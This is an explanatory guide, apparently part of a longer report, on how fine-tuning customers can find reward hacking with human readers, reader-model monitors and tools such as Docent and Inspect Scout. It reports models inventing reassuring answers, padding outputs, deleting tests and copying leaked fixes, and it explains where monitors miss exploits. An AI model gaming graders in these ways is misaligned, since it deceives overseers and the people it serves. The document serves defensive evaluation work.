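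Full access would help less than one might hope, because written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) reports a manual check of the reasoning behind 100 correct answers from each of six benchmarks, all by a small open model that handles images and text. On every benchmark, some correct answers followed from reasoning that contained mistakes. A reward for the final answer reinforces these responses along with the ones whose reasoning is sound.

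This is why OpenAI wants tasks to be "guess-proof". If a lucky guess earns full reward, the model can be right for the wrong reasons, and its stated reasoning may have little to do with its answer. As with the moderation models described earlier, an explanation written to fit a label can also read better than an honest one. Reasoning that describes a shortcut is strong evidence of an exploit, but readers learn much less from reasoning that looks respectable.

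### Prompts that nobody sampled

Suppose 2% of the questions clients send Copernicus are about subcontractors, and the model has learned to invent reassuring answers to them. A validation set of 20 questions drawn at random from real ones has a 67% chance of containing none about subcontractors. Reading the answers to the same 20 questions at ten different checkpoints, however carefully, doesn't change that chance. The set would need 149 questions to bring it below 5%.

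People write most validation sets by hand rather than drawing them at random, and they usually have the ordinary cases in mind. The set tends to miss the same cases as the grader because the same person wrote both. One of the most useful things a customer can do before a job starts is to list the kinds of request the model will get, using past correspondence if there is any, and check that each kind has at least a few validation prompts.

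Difficult requests deserve particular attention. In the persuasion experiment, the rate at which models used false information reached 73% after training against neutral listeners and nearly 100% after training against stubborn ones. Copernicus may likewise find that the first false promises go to clients who ask the same question three times. This is a guess, since the experiment compared separately trained models, but adding a few insistent clients to a validation set takes little work.

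On services that show only validation answers, an exploit can also occur in the answers to training prompts, which nobody can read. It helps if the customer uses the same list of request types to check that every type in the training data also occurs in the validation data.

### When experts disagree

A team that puts a specialist in charge of reading outputs assumes that specialists can recognize a good answer. OpenAI tells customers to test this before using reinforcement fine-tuning. Conscientious experts who work independently, with only the instructions and information that the model gets, should arrive at the same answers. If they don't, OpenAI suggests revising the task.

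Taken literally, the Copernicus example fails this test, because two security experts who saw the question about encryption in transit but not the policy could not know that the answer is "needs review". Putting the policy in the prompt would fix this and help the model too.

Published rates of agreement between human raters vary widely. In *MKA* (2026), pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time when checking AI agents' professional work against factual criteria, such as whether a computed value was within a tolerance. In *GDPval* (2025), experts judged which of several pieces of work from their own occupation was better, and they agreed 71% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% if there were no ties.

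Physicians fall somewhere between. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer to a medical question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were favourable, two physicians who gave verdicts at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The actual disagreement rate was only a little over a third lower than that.

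Statisticians measure agreement between annotators with a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement varies greatly within a single field. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts labelled claims in biomedical answers, and alpha ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure rests on only 16 claims. Agreement varies as widely in law. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.65 for classifying court decisions as formalistic or not. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators judged whether a simplified legal sentence kept its legal meaning, and alpha was 0.10, which is discouraging for a customer who wants to train a model to simplify contracts.

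Some disagreement is curable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a prompt more than doubled the odds that physicians would split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. The improvement to expect is modest, because this explained only about 3% of the variation. Almost none of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, so replacing a harsh reader wouldn't help much either. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over the borderline ones. (Part of that pattern is automatic, since the researchers measured an answer's quality by the same verdicts, but some of it remained after they corrected for this.)

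Two readers can also agree on most outputs without ever flagging the same exploit. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs contain an exploit. One reader catches two of them, a second reader catches two others, and both approve everything else. They agree on 96 of the 100 outputs, but kappa is slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar gap among scientists who judged whether the criticisms in peer reviews were correct. For reviews written by people, they agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12.

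Before training, it makes sense to give two specialists the same 20 or 30 prompts and to include some deliberately bad answers, such as the self-contradictory one about encryption. It matters more that both specialists reject the bad answers than that they agree overall. Even this check can fail, because two experts with the same training may share a misconception.

### Ten hours of a specialist's time

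Specialists are expensive, so having generalists read first and pass on only suspicious outputs can save money. This works well mostly when the exploit would look suspicious to a generalist.

Suppose a hospital is fine-tuning a model and can get ten hours of a specialist's time to read outputs from a late checkpoint. The specialist needs six minutes per output and so can read 100. (Some work takes far longer. Each comparison in *GDPval* took over an hour, so ten hours would have bought fewer than ten.) The exploit occurs in 2% of outputs, every output comes from a different prompt, and the specialist recognises 80% of the exploits they read. The hospital considers three plans:

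- Specialist only: the specialist reads 100 outputs chosen at random.
- Screening: generalists read 800 random outputs at three minutes each, which takes 40 hours, and the specialist reviews those they flag.
- Split: generalists read 400 outputs and the specialist reviews those they flag, then reads 50 others chosen at random.

The generalists also flag 10% of the outputs without the exploit, the same false-alarm rate as the experts in *EduPanel*. On average, the specialist then has 79 to 91 outputs to review under the screening plan and 89 to 96 under the split plan, so both plans fit into ten hours. The table gives the chance that the specialist recognises at least one exploit.

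| Share of exploits that generalists flag | Specialist only | Screening | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (crude) | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 40% | 80% | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| 2% (looks better than an honest answer) | 80% | 23% | 61% |

The 100 outputs in the first plan contain two exploits on average, and the 800 in the screening plan contain 16. Screening therefore does better if generalists pass more than two of the 16, or 12.5%, to the specialist. The specialist's own sensitivity hardly affects this threshold, because lower sensitivity reduces the chance of finding an exploit under every plan. At 44% sensitivity, the specialist working alone would have a 59% chance of finding one instead of 80%, and the threshold would still be 12.5%.

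If generalists flag 10% of exploits and 10% of everything else, the hospital has paid for 40 hours of reading to give the specialist what amounts to a random sample. In the bottom row, generalists flag ordinary answers five times as often as exploits, so the specialist sees fewer exploits than in a random sample of the same size.

That can happen whenever the exploit is more attractive than the honest answer. To a layperson, a clinical answer padded with doses and a treatment plan looks more thorough than a three-word diagnosis, and "needs review" looks evasive next to a firm "yes". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI outputs more often. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing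 that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This is a single error, but a screening plan relies on its least experienced reader to catch errors of this kind.

A clean screening result also looks better than it is. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in programming, rightly calls its rate a lower bound, because people reviewed only the runs that at least one automated check had flagged. A hospital that reports "no exploits in 800 outputs" should add that its specialist read about 80 of them.

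The split plan is a sensible default for a customer who doesn't know which row of the table applies. It gives up very little when the exploit is crude and keeps most of the protection when it isn't. If the specialist reads the random outputs first, they can turn what they find into a question that a generalist can answer, such as "Does the answer name more than one drug?" The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* suggests that non-experts could answer such a question reliably if it asks about a plain fact. The generalists can then count how many of several hundred outputs contain the exploit, which is a much better use of their 40 hours than judging whether anything seems wrong.

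### Many exploits are crude

Reading outputs does not always need a panel of specialists, since anyone could have caught the word-puzzle and headline exploits. Wen and colleagues accept that developers can usually tell from a few examples when a model has gone wrong. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a review panel that saw only the finished submissions cleared just 6.5% of 505 confirmed exploits.

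This is a strong argument for reading some outputs, however unqualified the reader, but a weaker argument that unqualified reading is enough. Published cases and counts of confirmed exploits leave out any exploit that nobody recognised. More importantly, customers fix the grader flaws that allow crude exploits, and after each repair the model trains against a grader that still has the flaws the reader missed. In OpenAI's clinical task, for example, a milder form of padding remained after the repair.

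A job needs a different kind of reader as its grader improves. After the first short run, a colleague who spends half an hour reading outputs with the instructions open will probably find whatever is badly wrong. Ten hours of a specialist's reading is more useful two or three versions of the grader later, when the outputs have started to look good.

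## What automated readers add

At three minutes each, 1,000 rollouts take a person 50 hours to read. A language model can read them far faster, and cheaply if they are short. At the output length in OpenAI's sample log, 1,000 rollouts total about 240,000 tokens. *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* points out that a single rollout from an agent with tools can be that long.

A model used this way, called a reader model here, may be the same kind of model as the grader, but its verdict goes to a person instead of into the reward. It can count the outputs that use a known exploit, or help a person notice an exploit that nobody has described yet.

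### Searching for a known exploit

Suppose someone reading the Copernicus outputs has found an explanation that promises encryption in transit, and the customer wants to know how common such promises are. A search could work like this:

1. A script sends the model one rollout at a time, with the client's question, the label, the explanation and the full policy.
2. A rubric asks a narrow question, such as "Does the explanation promise anything the policy doesn't state?", and gives examples of yes, no and unsure.
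3. The model quotes the promise and the closest passage in the policy, explains its reasoning, and then gives a verdict.
4. A person opens the flagged rollouts, checks the quotations and decides whether each flag is right.

The quotations matter because, as Dubois and colleagues warn, models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and a script can at least check that the quoted words exist. Models also sometimes start doing the task instead of judging it, so the instructions should mark where the rollout begins and ends. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting long transcripts and retesting the whole set-up after any change of model.

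An automated reader can quote a transcript accurately and still choose a passage that doesn't support its flag. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested whether AI research agents could locate the hack in a transcript, and concluded that current agents don't do this well enough. The person checking a flag should therefore also read the text surrounding the quoted passage.

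The rubric should also cover exploits that fail. A coding agent that deletes a test and still gets no reward has tried an exploit that may work at a later checkpoint. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect shortcuts in code. Classifiers trained only on successful exploits were often worse than chance at detecting attempts when the agent could edit the tests, while those trained on all attempts were nearly perfect.

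### Looking for patterns nobody has described

A model reading with a narrow rubric finds only the problems it lists, while a broad rubric relies on the model's own judgement of what is suspicious. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. Some agents found the official fix in the project's history and copied it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged one of these lookups to be "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers showed it a report describing the exploit.

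Models can summarise and group the rollouts, leaving the judgement to a person. *Gym-Anything* (2026) did this with 2,981 rollouts of agents operating ordinary software. It shuffled summaries of the rollouts into mixed batches, had a model list the recurring patterns in each batch, and counted each pattern among successes and failures. For example, the agent abandoned the program's normal interface for another tool in 38% of failures and 19% of successes. A customer looking for exploits could compare high-scoring and low-scoring outputs in the same way.

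Hodoscope compares groups of rollouts. A language model first summarises each tool call in general terms, so that two searches for a function in different projects get similar summaries. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, which the program uses to place similar actions close together on a map. The program then highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others, and a person clicks on a few points there to read the original actions.

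In the SWE-bench case, one model looked through the history in only 79 of its 4,006 actions, but those actions formed a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues also had the program suggest an order for reading the actions. In three tests, a person following that order would have reached the first confirmed exploit after about one, four and three actions on average, compared with about six, 91 and 29 in random order. The program also found a previously unknown flaw in another coding benchmark, Commit0. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

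An RFT customer could use checkpoints as the groups. The base model should be one of them, because an exploit that is equally common at two late checkpoints won't stand out when those two are compared. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a simpler process for answers without tool calls. A model compares rollouts with control responses, lists the rollouts' distinctive features and removes duplicates. It then scores every rollout for each feature, so the customer can count how often each one appears.

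### Docent and Inspect Scout

Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, can do both kinds of reading. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how it works. The user tells a coding agent what to investigate, and the agent writes a short program that combines database queries with reading steps. A query might select all rollouts from training step 30 with a reward above 0.7. A reading step then sends each row of the results to a language model with a prompt.

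Each step can use the output of the one before. In Transluce's example, a small model reads 100 transcripts and writes a sentence or two about the mistakes in each. A query gathers the summaries, and a larger model sorts them into five to ten categories. Users can inspect the prompts before approving the reading steps and open the original transcript from any row of the results. They can also upload human labels to measure how well a reader model performs.

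Transluce advises users to ask for data rather than confirmation of a theory. A model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if there isn't a real one. To compare checkpoints, it is safer to have the model score each output separately for something like unsupported promises, and then compare the totals.

Docent has changed recently, so older tutorials may be misleading. Transluce's *Search and clustering* explains how a search can return clickable citations to the transcript, but Transluce no longer recommends that page's workflow as the main one and directs users to Analysis Plans.

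Inspect Scout is an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute built with the software developer Meridian Labs. It runs scanners, which are functions that take part of a transcript and return a result. A scanner can be a word search or a question for a language model. According to the AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. It comes with scanners for refusals, for signs that a model has detected it is being tested, and for calls to tools that don't exist. An RFT customer would have to write a scanner for the particular exploit in their training run.

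The language-model scanner automatically requests an explanation that cites specific messages, and retries if the answer is in the wrong format. Users can run a scanner on ten transcripts, read the results, correct the rubric and extend the run. Scout works directly with logs from Inspect, the institute's testing software, so a customer would need to convert outputs exported from a hosted service.

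### Checking a reader model

Suppose a customer runs a reader model over 1,000 rollouts, 2% of which contain an exploit. The model flags 80% of the exploits (its detection rate, or sensitivity) and 5% of the other rollouts (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No exploit | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are right, but they are still useful. Someone can read all 65 flagged rollouts in just over three hours and find 16 exploits, whereas 65 rollouts chosen at random would contain one or two.

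The share of rollouts flagged is a poor estimate of prevalence. It is 6.5% here, more than three times the true figure. If the customer knows both error rates, they can correct it:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives a prevalence of (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. But if the false-alarm rate were 4%, the same 65 flags would imply 3.3%. The correction is too sensitive to the false-alarm rate to rely on when exploits are rare.

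The customer can't learn the detection rate from the flagged rollouts, because they would look the same whether the model caught 80% of the exploits or 16%. The rate would be 16% if the model produced the same 65 flags, 16 of them right, but the other 935 rollouts contained 84 exploits worded in a way the rubric didn't anticipate.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged rollouts. A sample of 100 would contain about nine of the 84 missed exploits. In the original case, with only four missed, it would have a 64% chance of containing none. If the person finds none, the rule of three puts the limit at 3% of the 935, or about 28 missed exploits. The model's detection rate could then still be as low as 16 out of 44, or 36%. With 300 clean rollouts, the limit falls to about nine missed exploits and the detection rate is at least 64%. (This assumes that the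 person recognises every exploit.)

The person should read the flagged and unflagged rollouts shuffled together, with both the flags and the grader's scores hidden. The customer can then weight the results as for any targeted sample. If the person reads 100 of 935 unflagged rollouts, for example, each exploit that the automated reader missed counts as about nine.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, estimate that measuring a detection rate precisely requires about 100 confirmed examples. Finding that many means screening around 1,000 transcripts by hand at a prevalence of 10%, or 5,000 at 2%. A quicker test is to add known exploits to the transcripts, such as outputs from an earlier failed run or hand-written answers that contradict their labels, but this measures only how well the model catches exploits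 like those.

### Measured performance

A detection rate of 80% with 5% false alarms is close to one published result. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 3,632 rollouts in which agents exploited flawed computer tasks, and on 2,352 honest rollouts. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each one looked. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the honest rollouts, it caught 82% of the exploits. It caught 44% when it was given only the tool calls and their results, without anything the agents had written. Detection may therefore be less reliable for customers whose provider hides the model's reasoning.

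Mohl and colleagues tested Scout scanners on agent benchmarks. One scanner looked for cases where the model could get the answer without doing the task, and another looked for tasks it could pass by guessing. The table applies their results and those from *Terminal Wrench* to the 1,000 rollouts with 20 exploits.

| Reader model and target | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Rollouts flagged | Flags that are right |
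|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, exploits, full transcript | 82% | 5% | 65 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4, exploits, actions only | 44% | 5% | 58 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4, answer within reach | 70% | 16% | 171 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer within reach | 42% | 5% | 57 | 8 |
| Either model, answer within reach | 75% | 20% | 211 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4, guessable task | 93% | 14% | 156 | 19 |

Using both models and counting a flag from either one finds about one more exploit than using GPT-5.4 alone, and adds about 39 false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from missing context. In one benchmark, for example, the agent is supposed to install software packages itself, but the scanners treated the missing packages as a fault. The human graders could see the scanners' verdicts, so their true agreement with the scanners may be lower than these figures suggest.

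Results vary a lot between reader models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 items from six public data sets. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 93% correctly with a 2% false alarm rate, while GPT-5 Nano classified 75% correctly with a 35% false alarm rate. For the four strongest models with complete results, the share of exploits detected was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two data sets of long rollouts with tool calls than on the others. The test also excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, so it didn't measure performance on the longest ones.

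One of those two data sets is TRACE, from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). It has 517 coding rollouts, including 268 exploits of 54 types. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rollouts, and three software engineers checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it judged rollouts one at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. These figures are easy to misread because the rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for exploits and one for honest rollouts. On this mix, a model that never flagged anything would score about 33%, and a model with no false alarms could score 45% by catching one exploit in eight.

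The models in TRACE were good at detecting altered tests but much worse at detecting leaked information, misuse of tools and manipulation of style, which depend more on context. Deshpande and colleagues read some of the models' explanations and found that they often excused an exploit because the user in the transcript had accepted it or because the agent had been open about it. Other explanations dismissed the exploit as poor engineering. A rubric can include an instruction to ignore such excuses, but in TRACE a more directed prompt didn't stop the models from calling exploits poor engineering.

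*EvilGenie* reports better results. As a judge of programming solutions, GPT-5 missed no known hack on problems with clear requirements and raised one false alarm. But only 12 of the 308 submissions were confirmed hacks, and people didn't review most of the unflagged submissions, so those could include others, as in the worked example.

Newer models will probably do better than most of those tested here. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable model was better at separating exploits from ordinary failures. The paper counts false alarms on failures separately from those on successes. This is a useful practice because a reader model that mistakes every bad answer for an exploit will send people many ordinary errors to review. But results vary so much with the task, the prompt and the available text that customers should measure error rates on their own outputs.

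### Shared blind spots

A reader model can do well on a benchmark and still miss the exploits in a particular job. Training reinforces the bad answers that the grader accepts, so the reader model needs to catch those. Suppose a grader rejects 80 of 100 bad answers and accepts 20. A reader model that catches 80% of bad answers, and whose mistakes are independent of the grader's, would catch about 16 of those 20. Another reader model also catches 80 of the 100, but the grader had already rejected 78 of them, so this model catches only two of the 20 that the grader accepted.

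Agreement between models doesn't rule this out. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled some of the runs, mostly difficult ones, including 23 on which the models agreed. The models were right about roughly 18 of the 23 and made the same mistake on the rest. This sample is too small and too difficult to estimate their overall accuracy. In TRACE, the three best models agreed 91% of the time but missed many exploits.

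Using a different model as the automated reader may help a little, but giving the reader different information is likely to help more. The same is true when adding a second grader. On the Copernicus job, the reader would need the question and the label.

Tests that don't rely on a model's judgment can help most. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has a flawed checker, and a secure checker is also available. A solution that passes the flawed checker but fails the secure one is a suspected exploit. Some of these solutions were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checker wasn't thorough enough to catch, so a person still has to review them. The ​paper reports how often models used the exploits, not how well detectors found them.

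*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) does something similar for language-model graders. Every ten training steps, the model in training answered 100 evaluation problems twice. The researchers counted the answers that were wrong according to the reference but accepted by the grader, grouped them by type, and measured the increase from before training. A customer of a hosted service could do this with 100 prompts whose answers an expert has checked, if the service provides outputs from several checkpoints.

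Independent tests can be wrong too. *EvilGenie* hid some test cases from the agents. Three of Claude's solutions used shortcuts and still passed the hidden cases, while some legitimate solutions failed one. The hidden cases added little to what the reader models found, but they cost almost nothing to run.

Wong and colleagues show that if a customer adds a good detector's output to the reward, the model is also trained to score well on the detector.

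### How much people should still read

People who work on automated readers disagree about how much reading to leave to them. Dubois and colleagues consider it essential to explore raw transcripts by hand before building a scanner, and warn that researchers are often tempted to skip this step. Husain and Shankar similarly want a person to annotate the first 30 outputs without help. The best evidence for their position is the SWE-bench exploit that Claude Opus 4.6 treated as routine, because people can't write a rubric for an exploit they haven't noticed, and a model may not flag it for them.

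Transluce's workflow leaves much more to models. A coding agent plans the analysis, other models read the transcripts and group the findings, and people review the plan and the cases the analysis flags. One argument for this approach is the volume of text. Mohl and colleagues cite agent tests that produce between 100 million and a billion tokens per task, which is too much to review manually. They also report that their scanners found problems that human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided or couldn't have found at all. Even experts often missed more than half of the errors in the studies described earlier.

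Jiang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models can do most of the reading. GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 coding rollouts. A second model's labels matched on 95.9% of an earlier set of about 107,000. People checked 305 of the final labels, with some help from a model, and agreed with 97.0%. But GPT-5.4 had a list of categories, the original and edited tests, and the results of running the code. This information makes a known exploit easier to recognise, so the results don't show that a model would detect a new one.

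Most of the disagreement is therefore about discovery. Once someone has described an exploit and checked the reader model's errors, people have little reason to count instances by hand across 1,000 rollouts. The case for people reading raw outputs is much stronger at the start of a job and whenever the grader or the model's behaviour changes. Tools like Hodoscope can help with that too, but a person still has to open the original text and decide what it means.

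In the worked example, a person with ten hours can read 200 of the 1,000 rollouts. A reasonable plan is to read 35 at random before running the reader model, then read the 65 it flags and 100 it doesn't, shuffled together. If the unflagged rollouts contain an exploit missing from the rubric, the customer can add it to the rubric and run the model on all 1,000 again.
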